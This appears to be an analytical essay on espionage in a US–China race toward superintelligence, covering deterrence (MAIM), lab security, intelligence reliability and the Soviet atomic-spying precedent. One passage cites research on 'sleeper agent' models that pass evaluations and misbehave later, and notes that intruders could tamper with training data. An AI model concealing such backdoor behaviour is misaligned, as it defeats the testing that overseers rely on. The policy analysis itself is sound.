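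The value of a lead is also uncertain. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, imagine that from 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing go ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a century of ordinary progress, and missile submarines designed to stay hidden for decades might become detectable. At that rate, a year's lead is worth ten years of normal research. But they report that security specialists have reached no consensus on what international stability will require, and nobody they interviewed was confident of predicting how AI will change it.

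Losing the lead through theft counts most directly against the lost-prize argument. Jordan thinks theft makes a model hardly worth building, but on Aschenbrenner's account a stolen model that can do AI research is very valuable, because the thief can use it to build the next one. If so, theft would start the most dangerous part of the race rather than make the race pointless.

A leader with far more chips might soon pull ahead again, which weakens both Aschenbrenner's objection and Jordan's argument. Aschenbrenner replies that China may be able to build data centres faster than the United States. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, adds that Chinese developers could get round chip controls by distilling a stolen model into smaller, cheaper ones. That would help them run and sell the stolen capability,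 but training a successor would still take a great deal of compute.

The objection is weaker against the deterrence argument, because knowing how far a rival has progressed does not by itself shorten the leader's lead. It also assumes that the United States ought to win, so a reader in Beijing could accept the rest of the reasoning and conclude that China should spy more.

### Losing the margin for safety

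Aschenbrenner's other reason for wanting a lead applies to whichever country holds it. He thinks a country that is one or two years ahead has a reasonable chance of getting safety right. It could, for example, spend an extra six months during an intelligence recursion on alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. With a lead of one or two months, he thinks it would have no room for that.

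*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that people who care about AI safety may have reason to oppose espionage even if they don't mind which project wins. A project that is secure in its lead can spend more time and money on safety. Espionage shortens that lead, because it can help a laggard catch up but does little for the leader. It also increases enmity, which in models of technology races means how much worse a team finds a rival's safe victory than its own. The greater the enmity, the bigger the risks a team will take to prevent its rival from winning. Espionage therefore makes a catastrophic accident more likely, and such an accident would harm everybody.

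Suppose the leader is ten months ahead and thorough safety testing takes six months. The leader can run every test and still finish four months before its rival. If spies cut the lead to three months, it has to drop at least half the tests or finish second.

Each step of the argument is open to dispute. The claim about leads comes from game-theoretic models, not all of which find that a close race is more dangerous. The claim about enmity rests largely on the distrust that followed the discovery of the atomic spies, but two governments that already fear domination by each other may not come to distrust each other much more. The argument also requires the leader to know that it is ahead, and without spies it might not. A commenter under the post objected that these models cover only what happens inside the research projects. A government that believed a rival was far ahead, and that everyone's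 survival was at stake, might respond with a conventional or even a nuclear attack. A wide lead could therefore provoke an attack even though it gives the leader more time for safety.

The post describes some drawbacks of its own advice, since secrecy is the most obvious defence against spies. Researchers already struggle to explain why large AI systems behave as they do. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom the post cites, expects competition to push companies into deploying systems whose real goals they do not understand, and secrecy would leave fewer people able to notice. Secrecy also tends to last longer than the reasons for it, a lesson the historian Alex Wellerstein draws from the nuclear case. The post suggests that secrecy may help to explain why the United States built a large thermonuclear arsenal without seriously studying what a thermonuclear war would do.

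Security checks can also drive away skilled people who are not spies. During the Cold War the United States deported Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born aerospace engineer, over unproven allegations that he was a spy, and he went on to build missiles for China. In AI, a laboratory that took security seriously might turn away good researchers, and a less scrupulous rival would hire them. That would weaken the more careful laboratory and, despite its security, shrink the lead that was supposed to give it time for safety work.

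How serious these harms are depends on what a government wants to hide. Companies that sell access to their models mostly keep the weights private already, so guarding them better would change little for outside researchers. Classifying the training methods, as Arnold proposes for the riskiest models, would do much more harm, because safety researchers can't explain what a model does without knowing how the company trained it.

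The safety objection applies to both arguments for spying. Theft narrows the lead, which the lost-prize argument welcomes. Jordan would reply that nobody cuts corners for a prize that theft has made worthless, so the dispute is partly about whether any prize remains. For the deterrence argument, even information about a rival's progress may do harm, because a laboratory that learns its rival is two weeks behind may skip a test it would otherwise have run. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat of sabotage will stop both sides from racing. The length of the lead hardly matters if it does, but if it fails, the rivals will be close together and well informed about each other in the final stage of the race.

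### When watching looks like an attack

Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues, among other things, that the spying on which MAIM depends could itself set off the escalation MAIM is meant to prevent. If superintelligence brings world dominance, each side has strong reason to hide its work and hunt for spies. Access that shows how far a rival has got may also reveal how to reach superintelligence first, and Arnold sees only "a fine line" between the two uses. The victim cannot tell which use the spy intends. Arnold adds that the United States and the Soviet Union tacitly allowed each other some room to spy, yet botched missions still came close to causing a dangerous escalation. He leaves open whether either AI power would accept the other's spying for the sake of stability.

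There is especially little difference between watching and theft in AI because the most informative evidence of progress is often the method itself. Arnold thinks chips and data centres are poor guides on their own, and wants each side to follow the other's new algorithms, model architectures and ways of learning more from less data. An analyst who understands these well enough to judge their importance is close to being able to use them. More accurate watching therefore looks more like theft to the side being watched, and is partly theft.

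Public accusations already blur these categories. Axios described the conduct in Kratsios's memo as querying models through proxy accounts, while the Washington Examiner called it espionage and said foreigners were breaking into American networks. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions over covert distillation. The September accusations came weeks before a planned summit between the American and Chinese presidents. *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026) described them as threatening to intensify friction, though this was a reporter's expectation and not a measured effect. If Washington considers sanctions over queries to a commercial product, it may be unwilling to ignore an intruder inside a laboratory.

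The intruder may also have come to do damage. The Cipher Brief piece treats theft and sabotage as twin risks and cites an experiment in which researchers built "sleeper agent" models, which looked harmless in evaluations and misbehaved later. An intruder who can read a company's training data may be able to alter it too. If the company finds traces of the intruder, it knows that someone was there but perhaps not what they changed, and it may have to distrust every model it has trained since the break-in. Scholars call the general problem the cybersecurity dilemma. A state that breaks into a rival's network only to protect itself looks to the rival as if it is preparing an attack. Under MAIM, which rests on the threat of sabotage, the rival would often be right to suspect this. A company that has just discovered an intrusion may not know how far its rival has escalated.

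Governments may struggle to calm such a crisis. The Cipher Brief warns that Chinese hackers could end up knowing more about unreleased American models than American leaders do. Officials in Washington would then have to explain to Beijing a project they had not seen, or work out why Beijing was alarmed.

Suspicion weakens the deterrence argument most, because that argument depends on both sides tolerating the spying and interpreting it correctly. The lost-prize argument depends only on theft succeeding, though a victim that resents the theft is likely to improve its security.

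### Secrecy and observation at once

Arnold's two essays are hard to reconcile. In the first, he wants the American government to enforce secrecy for new algorithms and architectures. In the second, he wants rivals to observe each other better, and the additional signs of progress he would have them track include algorithms and architectures. An American laboratory that followed the first essay would hide from China much of what Arnold says in the second that China needs to see. He might answer that the second essay only sets out what MAIM would require to work, but he also calls MAIM a necessary starting point and writes that the stability of the century may depend on improving it, so he seems to want both secrecy and observation.

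A government could try to protect its own laboratories from spies while spying on its rival's. Each government would prefer that arrangement, but if both kept spies out, neither could see what the other was doing. Arnold thinks Chinese laboratories are probably already much harder to infiltrate than American ones, so equally tight American security would bring this outcome closer. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid the problem by recommending only enough security to stop terrorists and rogue insiders, but Arnold wants safeguards that determined states could not break.

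A more promising approach is to reveal how much a method achieves while hiding how it works. A laboratory could state that a new training procedure reaches the same test scores with a third of the compute. Its rival could then adjust its estimates without learning the procedure. But the rival would have to believe the statement, and a laboratory that fears sabotage has reason to understate its progress, as Arnold himself expects states to do. Spies could check the claim only if the laboratory had failed to keep the procedure secret.

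Arnold's system of tiers makes this harder by imposing the strictest secrecy on the riskiest models, which a worried rival most needs to see. The two sides can combine secrecy with mutual observation only if they agree on a way to prove claims about a model without handing over the model or its recipe. Otherwise, military-grade security would also shut out the spies whose reports might have reassured the other side.

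### Where the two cases part

Much of the disagreement depends on five questions that evidence can at least narrow. The first is whether spies can tell how far a rival has got. If they usually cannot, deterrence through espionage has no reliable basis. The second is whether spying transfers the capability itself as well as news of it. The lost-prize argument and the fear of losing the lead both assume that it does, while supporters of deterrence would be better off if spies brought back only the news. The third, which underlies the dispute over the safety margin, is whether knowing a rival's position makes a laboratory calmer or more reckless. The fourth is whether rivals will accept being watched or defend themselves against it. Hendrycks and colleagues need them to accept it, and Arnold doubts that they will. The fifth is whether agreed inspection could provide the same information without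 the theft. If it could, both sides might lose little by giving up their spies' reports, and Arnold could have both secrecy and observation.

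## Can spies tell how far a rival has got?

Spies can judge a rival's progress only if they get inside its laboratories. The better-known evidence that spies have done so concerns American companies, and much of it comes from people who suspect an intrusion but have not traced one.

### Penetration of American laboratories

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The New York Times reported the theft, citing two unnamed people who knew of it, in an article The Star reprinted as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). The sources said the hacker never reached the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. In their view the hacker was acting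 alone and not for any foreign state, so they did not treat the theft as a threat to national security.

This kind of access would reveal a rival's progress. The article does not link any foreign government to the theft, but OpenAI formed its view of the hacker without asking the FBI to check it. The public learned of the break-in more than a year later, and only because two people talked to a newspaper. Other companies may have had break-ins that never became public.

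*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), the report by the consultancy Gladstone AI on which Arnold relies, makes the much bolder claim that the Chinese government has almost certainly penetrated every frontier laboratory in the United States. Harris and Harris spent twelve months on the study and interviewed more than 100 people, including laboratory staff, former intelligence officers and special forces operators. A former defence official with long experience of counterintelligence told them that all the laboratories were almost certainly severely penetrated. A former senior intelligence official described secret cases in which China had obtained unpublished Google research and made it widely available to university students. In an earlier investigation, insiders had told the consultancy that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models.

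A former OpenAI researcher reportedly described two weaknesses in the company's systems. One could have given outsiders access to the weights of its most valuable model, and the other would have let any employee copy weights out without anyone noticing. The researcher said security staff and managers knew about both and left them unfixed for months.

Arnold (War on the Rocks, 2025) supposes that the Gladstone team owed its unusual access to a relationship with the federal government. But the access was to people, and a former official who judges that a laboratory is compromised may be relying on secret evidence or on what everyone in the field believes. Readers cannot tell which, because most of the witnesses are unnamed and parts of the text are blacked out. The weaknesses at OpenAI are evidence of what an intruder could have done. Harris and Harris write that "we should assume" Beijing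 knows every algorithmic secret of the American laboratories, which is sensible advice for planning a secure project but is not a finding. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* calls the report hawkish in tone, though it notes that the report argues neither for nor against a government-run "Manhattan Project" for AI. The report is good evidence that the laboratories were easy to enter, but weaker evidence of how often spies entered them or what they learned.

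An American court convicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding in January 2026 on 14 counts of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets, according to an opinion column in Splice Today. He had taken more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI infrastructure, including the design of its own AI chips, and the column says he passed them to companies linked to the Chinese state. The FBI called it the first American conviction for economic espionage involving AI. The engineering documents Ding took would help a rival build a similar system but would reveal little about how Google's next model was progressing. His conviction also doesn't prove that an intelligence service had a standing source inside the company.

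### American access to Chinese laboratories

Far less is public about spying in the other direction. In AI Frontiers, Arnold writes that the United States has monitored China's AI progress closely for years, probably since 2015, when Beijing published its industrial plan Made in China 2025. He cites no case of the United States penetrating a Chinese laboratory. *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief about what American agencies missed, cites none either, though it notes that much of their work is classified. Nobody can tell from such accounts whether the agencies have no sources in Chinese companies or have good ones that they keep secret.

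Arnold gives several reasons to expect that Beijing sees more than Washington does. China's security services face far fewer legal limits on domestic surveillance, which makes foreign spying there harder. The leading Chinese companies also have close ties to the government and must assist it when it asks. In the United States, The Star notes, federal and Californian law forbid OpenAI to turn people away because of their nationality. A senior researcher at a leading American laboratory told Harris and Harris that well over half of frontier researchers there were born abroad and that many were Chinese nationals. Harris and Harris also describe how Chinese services pressure people through relatives in China. This may make recruitment easier, but it is not evidence against any particular researcher, and it does not show how many have given way.

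American services probably have fewer such openings. Hoover Institution researchers found that more than half of the people behind DeepSeek's five openly available research papers had never left China to study or work. Such people have had fewer chances to meet a foreign recruiter and probably have no family within a foreign government's reach. American laboratories also leak without any help from spies. Harris and Harris say they were already hearing about companies' secret training runs in 2020, when they were independent researchers with friends in the industry.

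Many Chinese companies publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and test for as long as they like. An American analyst can therefore measure a released Chinese model more thoroughly than a Chinese analyst can measure an American one that is available only through a company's website. But a released model gives only a minimum estimate of what its developer can do, because the company chooses what to publish and when, and may keep a better model for itself or for the state.

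To measure a lead, Washington also needs to know how far American projects have got, and it may not. Harris and Harris write that the American government lacks a clear view of the most capable models trained in the United States. One former researcher told them that companies were trying to stop technical staff from talking to officials. Harris and Harris conclude that the Chinese government may at times know more than Washington about OpenAI's latest advances. A president might then hear from his spies that a Chinese laboratory had reached a certain score on a difficult test, without knowing whether an American company had reached the same score six months earlier.

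### Poor indicators, late reports and scattered work

Arnold argues that a service may misjudge its rival even after getting inside, partly because analysts rely too heavily on chips, computing power and data centres. He imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. The United States sabotages the project, China retaliates, and the two sides begin to escalate. He also imagines the opposite mistake, in which American spies fail to notice that a Chinese company has adopted a powerful new model design. China then reaches superintelligence first, and the United States finds out too late.

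Arnold's remedy is to follow more signs, including talent and energy as well as algorithms. That would make analysts less dependent on any one misleading sign, but they still wouldn't know how much weight to give each. Nobody has ever watched a country reach superintelligence, so an analyst who sees a sudden rise in electricity use or hiring has no earlier case to compare it with.

Reports may also arrive too late. An agent has to notice something and find a safe way to pass it on, analysts have to compare it with other material, and officials have to decide what to do. This could easily take a month. If AI systems have begun to speed up research tenfold, a month-old report describes a project that has since made ten months of progress at the ordinary rate. Arnold's worst case is the "fast takeoff" described by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which the decisive stage lasts minutes, hours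 or days. Even good espionage would then be useful only for seeing the preparations.

It is harder to tell how far a rival has got when its work is spread across many laboratories. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, many of them with several sites, and more in allied countries. If, for illustration, a service had a 70 per cent chance of getting a good source in any one laboratory, it would probably see inside the laboratory it cares about most. But with twelve laboratories and independent chances, it would have only about a 1 per cent chance of good sources in all of them. Even at 90 per cent for each, the chance would be only 28 per cent. A service can therefore often learn that one company is not close to a breakthrough, but it can rarely be sure that no company is.

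This difficulty is smaller if only a few projects could plausibly succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja note that frontier development takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to hide underground easily. Satellite analysts could therefore narrow the list of projects for spies to concentrate on. This would work less well if a company's breakthrough were a better algorithm, which it might first test on modest hardware.

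### Lies in both directions

A laboratory can also deceive spies. Arnold expects a state that fears sabotage to use false information, perhaps designed with the help of advanced AI, to understate its progress. He notes that this would be rational for each side but bad for both, especially if the other side caught the lie and began to doubt other information as well.

A company may exaggerate its progress as easily as understate it, whether to attract money or to discourage rivals. There was suspicion of this in Washington in January 2025, after DeepSeek had shown that it could nearly match the best American models. Senator Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked whether the company's AI was as powerful as it claimed, and said someone had suggested to him that China "may be lying", according to Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency,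 Skepticism on Hill* (2025). An analyst who knows that a rival has reason to lie, but not in which direction, cannot simply adjust its claims up or down.

Well-placed spies are the best remedy for deception, because it is hard to lie to the people doing the work. A company can put out a misleading press release in an afternoon, but to mislead a spy on its training team, it would have to mislead the rest of the team too, or discover the spy and feed her false documents. Two sources who do not know of each other are even harder to fool, which is why Moscow was reassured about the plutonium bomb when two atomic spies gave matching accounts.

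### The DeepSeek surprise

DeepSeek's release of its reasoning model R1 is a rare case in which we can compare what officials expected with what was already public. The company released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and claimed that R1 beat OpenAI's reasoning model o1 on several tests. Within days, its chatbot was the most downloaded app in more than 120 countries.

According to The Cipher Brief, senior policymakers from both the Biden and the Trump administrations, along with many leading AI developers, professed to be surprised by DeepSeek. The policymakers may have known more than they admitted, since an official who had learned of it from a secret source could hardly have said so. The Cipher Brief also cites reports that some Pentagon employees had used DeepSeek's chatbot in the autumn of 2024. So somebody in the government had noticed the company, but if there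 was a warning, it doesn't seem to have reached the people at the top.

Katrina Mulligan, who works on OpenAI's ties with military and intelligence officials, said in June 2025 that her team had briefed members of the National Security Council and the Department of Energy before the company released its first reasoning model. The team told them it believed OpenAI was four to six months ahead of its competitors. DeepSeek caught up about five months later, so the estimate was about right. But The Washington Times (2025) quotes Mulligan as saying that the moment was "jarring" for OpenAI, its competitors and the government, because they had not expected a Chinese laboratory to be the first to catch up.

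Much of the information that might have corrected this was public. Chinese media had published long, admiring profiles of DeepSeek since 2023, the year it was founded, describing its ambition to build artificial general intelligence and its large new offices. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, had published several articles about it. DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou, a city that offers companies up to 250 million yuan (about $34 million) a year towards computing power for developing models. According to The Cipher Brief, an analyst who followed Chinese industrial policy would have known to watch companies there, though it acknowledges that all of this is easier to see in hindsight.

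*Written Testimony of Tim Fist* (2025), prepared for a House subcommittee hearing in April, points out that DeepSeek caught Washington off guard even though its research was public and people knew it relied on American chips. Huawei had done the same in 2023 with a phone whose advanced chip came from a Chinese factory. Fist blames a lack of people in government who have worked on very large models. When Washington first reacted to DeepSeek, it had only the company's own description of what its models could do. He would like a permanent team to test foreign models and predict the abilities of unreleased ones from published research, code and other signs. According to The Cipher Brief, intelligence analysts must also get burdensome approval before asking American companies about a new technology, because their agencies treat such conversations as foreign intelligence collection.

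Arnold uses DeepSeek's R1 to show that algorithms can matter more than hardware, and that watching chips alone would have missed the advance. But R1 is weak evidence about whether spies can tell how far a rival has got, since DeepSeek had published enough to alert a careful reader. Officials had the information and either did not look at it or did not know what it meant. More spies would not have fixed that, because their reports would have gone to the same overstretched analysts.

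The model's release did not end the confusion. Some commentators called it a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957, but Fist thought this misleading because DeepSeek's best work was comparable to American models from about eight months earlier. By June 2025, within six months, officials had gone from being surprised by DeepSeek to suspecting that they had overrated it. The Japan Times (2025) describes a growing conviction in Washington that the capabilities behind DeepSeek's rise may have been exaggerated and had relied heavily on American technology. A senior official said that the company was helping China's military and had tried to use shell companies in South-East Asia to get advanced chips.

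A spy could have helped with the second of these judgements. Anyone could test R1, but testing it did not reveal how many chips DeepSeek had used, where it had got them or how much it had borrowed from American models. These questions were about events inside the company, and Washington was still arguing about them months after the release.

### Disagreement in 2026

Outsiders did not get much better at judging a rival's progress after 2025, or at least they did not agree with one another. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* describes the excitement over GLM-5.2, a freely available Chinese model that seemed to match Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at carrying out long tasks on its own. Prominent people in Silicon Valley praised it and asked how quickly China would close the gap. First impressions over a weekend are poor evidence of a model's quality, but the excitement suggests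 that observers had underestimated the Chinese laboratories.

Estimates of the American lead at the time ranged from almost nothing to nine months. According to Axios, Stanford University's AI Index suggested that Chinese models had largely closed the gap in quality, while David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, put the lead at six to nine months. Another article in The Cipher Brief, on how quickly armies adopt AI, says that open Chinese models trail by three to six months and that Epoch AI's estimate is closer to seven. Mahmood (2026) told the House committee on China in April that Epoch AI had found Chinese models trailing by seven months on average since 2023.

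Some of the spread in these estimates comes from measuring different things. A Chinese model can match an American one on a standard test and still do worse on long practical tasks, and its developer may lack the chips to serve millions of customers. The average gap since 2023 may also differ from the gap today. These estimates covered models that anyone could use without spying, so the uncertainty must be larger for models that companies keep to themselves. Alex Stamos, formerly head of security at Facebook, told Axios that the Chinese might well have private models that were "really, really good", and that Americans would be arrogant to assume otherwise. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that outsiders had limited visibility into the models China does not release.

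These examples all concern American misjudgements of China. American senators, officials and companies say publicly when China surprises them, so their errors are easy to find. Chinese leaders may have misjudged American companies just as badly without leaving a comparable public record.

### How much one report is worth

Even a fairly good source can mislead a government that acts on its reports. Suppose, as an invented example, that there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival is near a breakthrough, and that a service has a source in the rival's laboratory. She raises the alarm 80 per cent of the time when the rival is near, but also 20 per cent of the time when it is not, because she has misread a document or believed a boast. If she raises the alarm, the chance that the rival is near is only about 31 per cent.

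In 100 such situations, the rival would be near a breakthrough in 10, and the source would correctly warn of 8 of them. She would also give false alarms in 18 of the other 90. The government would therefore hear 26 warnings, of which 8 are right, so one warning raises the chance that the rival is near a breakthrough from 10 per cent to about 31 per cent. Although the source is right four times out of five, more than two-thirds of her warnings are false, because the rival is usually not near a breakthrough.

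A second source of the same quality helps a great deal if she is independent of the first. Both would warn correctly in 6.4 of the 10 real cases and falsely in 3.6 of the other 90, so two warnings raise the chance that the case is real to 64 per cent. But if half the time the second source is only repeating the first, or has seen the same planted document, two warnings raise it only to 40 per cent. An agency that does not know where its sources get their information may wrongly assume the higher figure.

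Whether a government should sabotage its rival depends on these figures and on how bad each mistake would be. Let q be the chance that the rival is near a breakthrough. If sabotage would work, and would have little downside when the danger is real, it is worthwhile when a missed breakthrough would be more than (1 − q)/q times as bad as a needless attack.

| What the government has heard | Chance that the rival is near | How many times worse a missed breakthrough must be than a needless attack |
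|---|---|---|
| The source sees nothing alarming | 3% | 36 |
| Nothing, because it has no source | 10% | 9 |
| One warning | 31% | 2.25 |
| Two warnings, half the time from a shared origin | 40% | 1.5 |
| Two independent warnings | 64% | 0.6 |

If a government fears for its survival, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect, it might consider a missed breakthrough ten times as bad as a needless attack. The table implies that it should then attack even without a source, but hold back if it has a source who sees nothing alarming. A spy is therefore useful to such a government mainly because she can reassure it. In the example, she reassures it in 74 cases out of 100 and is right in 72 of them. This is the best argument that even imperfect spying makes a rivalry safer, though in the other two cases the reassured government is about to lose the race.

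Spying can do harm if a government is less frightened. A government that thinks a missed breakthrough is only four times as bad as a needless attack would leave its rival alone if it had no source, but with one it would attack on a single warning that is probably false. The risk of a false alarm grows with each report. A source of this quality who reports every three months on a rival that is never near a breakthrough has a 59 per cent chance of giving at least one false alarm within a year, if each report is independent of the last. If both sides have such a source, the chance that at least one of them gets a false alarm is 83 per cent.

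The evidence a government needs also depends on how it plans to respond. If the alarm proves false, secretly slowing a rival's training run does much less harm than bombing a data centre would, so it is reasonable to slow a run on weaker evidence. Having a range of hostile acts, from mild to severe, therefore helps, provided the victim sees the mild ones as mild.

### Whether the danger comes from MAIM or from the race

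In a RAND commentary on MAIM, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr are among the critics who warn that a state might attack too early on poor intelligence. In a later RAND essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr says he thinks intelligence on a rival's progress is unlikely to be reliable enough to justify a war, and that there is no obvious threshold for acting. He wants the powers to rely on mutual restraint and resilience.

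The lack of a threshold is a serious problem for any calculation like the one above, which assumes that a rival either is near a breakthrough or is not. Hendrycks and Khoja propose an intelligence recursion as the threshold, but companies automate their research gradually, so it is unclear when a recursion has begun. Insiders told Harris and Harris that by February 2025 AI was already writing as much as half of their laboratory's code, and that they expected it to write three-quarters by the end of that year. A spy could report both figures correctly and still leave her government unsure whether the rival had crossed the threshold.

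Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without exact lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure might bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold. A vague line discourages a careful rival from coming near it, but it is less useful to an analyst who has to decide whether the rival has crossed it, and whose mistake would start the crisis.

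MAIM's defenders reply to the RAND commentary and Arnold mainly by arguing that in any race to superintelligence, states would struggle to see how far their rivals had got. Without MAIM, they think, governments would be just as frightened, would have no agreed escalation ladder, and could still bomb a data centre because of a rumour.

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that refusing to adopt MAIM would not give governments a more accurate view of their rivals' progress. But the same mistaken report can lead to different actions under different policies. A government used to competing might respond to a false alarm by spending more on its own laboratories, which is wasteful and perhaps dangerous but harms nobody directly. A government that has prepared sabotage in advance and considers it legitimate self-defence can act on the same alarm within days. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that diplomatic norms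 will come to accept such sabotage. If the norms change this way, each false alarm becomes more likely to end in an attack, although each attack may also do less damage to relations. Whether MAIM makes things safer on balance depends on which effect is larger, and their argument that the race is dangerous anyway does not settle that.

One answer to the problem of late reports is that a recursion would probably take months to years, but how much this helps depends on where in that range it falls. Suppose a spy takes two months to notice that the recursion has begun, and her government takes another two to confirm the report and choose a response. If the recursion lasts three years, the government still has more than two and a half years to warn its rival, negotiate and try mild sabotage first. If it lasts six months, the government has two months. If it lasts three months, the government is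 not ready to respond until a month after the recursion has ended. Because no recursion has ever happened, a government cannot know in advance how long one will take.

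## Does spying hand over the capability along with the news?

A government that spies only to avoid surprise wants its agents to report only how far the rival has got. This is hard because the people who know how well a project is going usually also know how it works, and they write about both in the same documents. Soviet espionage against the Manhattan Project is the best-documented case, since American codebreakers read some of the Soviet cables and historians later worked in Soviet archives.

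### What Moscow learned about the bomb

Some of the Soviet spies' reports contained only news, from which nobody could have built a bomb. According to Carnegie Corporation's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an account of the historian David Holloway's research, an agent in London confirmed in September 1941 that Britain had decided to build an atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who spied from inside the Manhattan Project, later reported that the Americans planned to test a bomb on 10 July 1945 and to use it against Japan if it worked. Moscow also learned from him how few bombs the United States had after the war (nine in 1946 and thirteen in 1947).

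But Fuchs also sent methods. Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root* says that in September 1945 he told the courier Harry Gold how fast the Americans were producing uranium-235 and plutonium, and passed on some advanced ideas for better bombs. The same report therefore gave Moscow both news of American progress and technical help. A month later Lavrenti Beria, the security chief who ran the Soviet bomb programme, had a detailed plan of the American plutonium bomb.

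The stolen plan was valuable because the Western Allies had cornered the world's best uranium ore. An atomic bomb needs a critical mass, which is enough uranium-235 or plutonium to sustain a chain reaction. The simplest design fires one piece of uranium-235 into another, but separating enough uranium-235 from the poorer ore left to the Soviet Union would have been slower and more expensive than using it to make plutonium. The plutonium bomb uses conventional explosives to squeeze a core inwards, which is called implosion. The critical mass falls with the square of the density, so a core squeezed to twice its normal density needs only a quarter as much material. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* points out that the stolen implosion design therefore weakened the Allied policy of controlling materials.

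The spies also sent methods of separating uranium isotopes, plans of the Oak Ridge enrichment plant, data on a Canadian reactor, 162 micrograms of uranium-235 and part of a bomb's triggering mechanism. In September 1944 Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific director, was working through a new batch of about 3,000 pages, according to *Notes on Dark Sun*, a summary of Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb. The physicist Yakov Terletsky, who joined the department handling this material after the war, found about 10,000 pages in its safes. Fewer than one in a thousand Manhattan Project employees had spied for Moscow.

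Despite the volume of the material, Beria suspected that the Americans had planted it to lure the Soviet Union into spending heavily on work with no future. He and his scientists had reason to be careful, since the programme's leaders had grounds to expect execution if the first test failed. So it mattered that two spies supplied matching versions of the plutonium design.

Soviet leaders had learned a good deal about the Manhattan Project from spies by 1945, but they felt no urgency until the Americans destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which was public news. Stalin then told Kurchatov to ask for whatever he liked, and the stolen methods helped the crash programme that followed.

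### How much time the theft saved

The Soviet Union tested a copy of the American plutonium bomb on 29 August 1949, about four years after the first American test. Holloway, the leading specialist on the subject, judges that it could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence from the West, because its physicists and engineers were already strong. If he is right, spying shortened the American monopoly from six or seven years to about four. His estimate is an informed judgement and does not come from a detailed model of the programme.

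The historian Michael Gordin doubts that atomic spying saved the Soviets any time. Their scientists repeatedly checked the stolen data and adapted it, which he thinks may have taken as long as doing the work unaided. *Notes on Dark Sun* repeats a story from the Soviet physicist Roald Sagdeev about this checking. When theorists brought Kurchatov a new formula, he would silently open his safe, compare it with the American papers and, if it was wrong, tell them to try again. Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, thinks the time saved is hard to measure because the Soviets redid all the work independently. He adds that most of the labour in making a bomb goes into producing the uranium or plutonium. The spies sent some information on this, but the Soviets had to work out most of it themselves.

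Kurchatov wrote at the time that espionage had let his team skip many laborious stages of the problem. He was writing to Mikhail Pervukhin, a senior party official who presumably wanted to hear that the intelligence was useful, but Kurchatov was also the person best placed to know. Checking a design is usually easier than inventing one, so the intelligence probably saved some time, even if two or three years is too high an estimate.

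Gordin concedes that the spying "surely saved much uncertainty". In a research programme this is close to saving time, because a team that knows which of five approaches will work doesn't spend years on the other four. Stalin chose to imitate the American route because he thought it the fastest and most reliable. Without that knowledge, a team might have finished in 1950 or in 1954, depending on luck.

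The Soviets got some of this certainty without spying. A CIA study of the agency's failure to predict the 1949 Soviet test lists knowing for certain that a bomb could work as one of the Soviet advantages. Many American scientists argued in the late 1940s that this had been the only real secret, and that Hiroshima had revealed it. General Groves thought that keeping industrial know-how secret could still raise a rival's costs and delay its bomb. Wellerstein thinks both positions have some merit.

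If the scientists were even partly right, news of a success always transfers a little capability, because it shows rivals that the goal is reachable and worth paying for. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) similarly concludes that once an AI developer has demonstrated a capability, others can reproduce it at a falling cost as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads.

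### Did the theft help to start the Korean War?

The Korean War is the most serious consequence historians have attributed to the time that spying saved the Soviets. Stalin may have agreed to the war in 1950 partly because he had the bomb, which he probably would not have had that year without spying. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that even if Gordin is right that the spies only reduced uncertainty, a later bomb would have been substantially more likely without them, and so would a later war or no war.

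Documents support part of this. In American RadioWorks' *Stalin's Go-ahead*, the historian Kathryn Weathersby describes a Soviet summary of Stalin's talks with the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, in April 1950. Stalin said the international situation had changed, citing first the Communist victory in China, then the alliance with China and the Soviet bomb. He still feared that the Americans would intervene. A contributor to a roundtable of historians published by ISSF, an online forum on international security, calls the end of the American nuclear monopoly "undoubtedly a factor".

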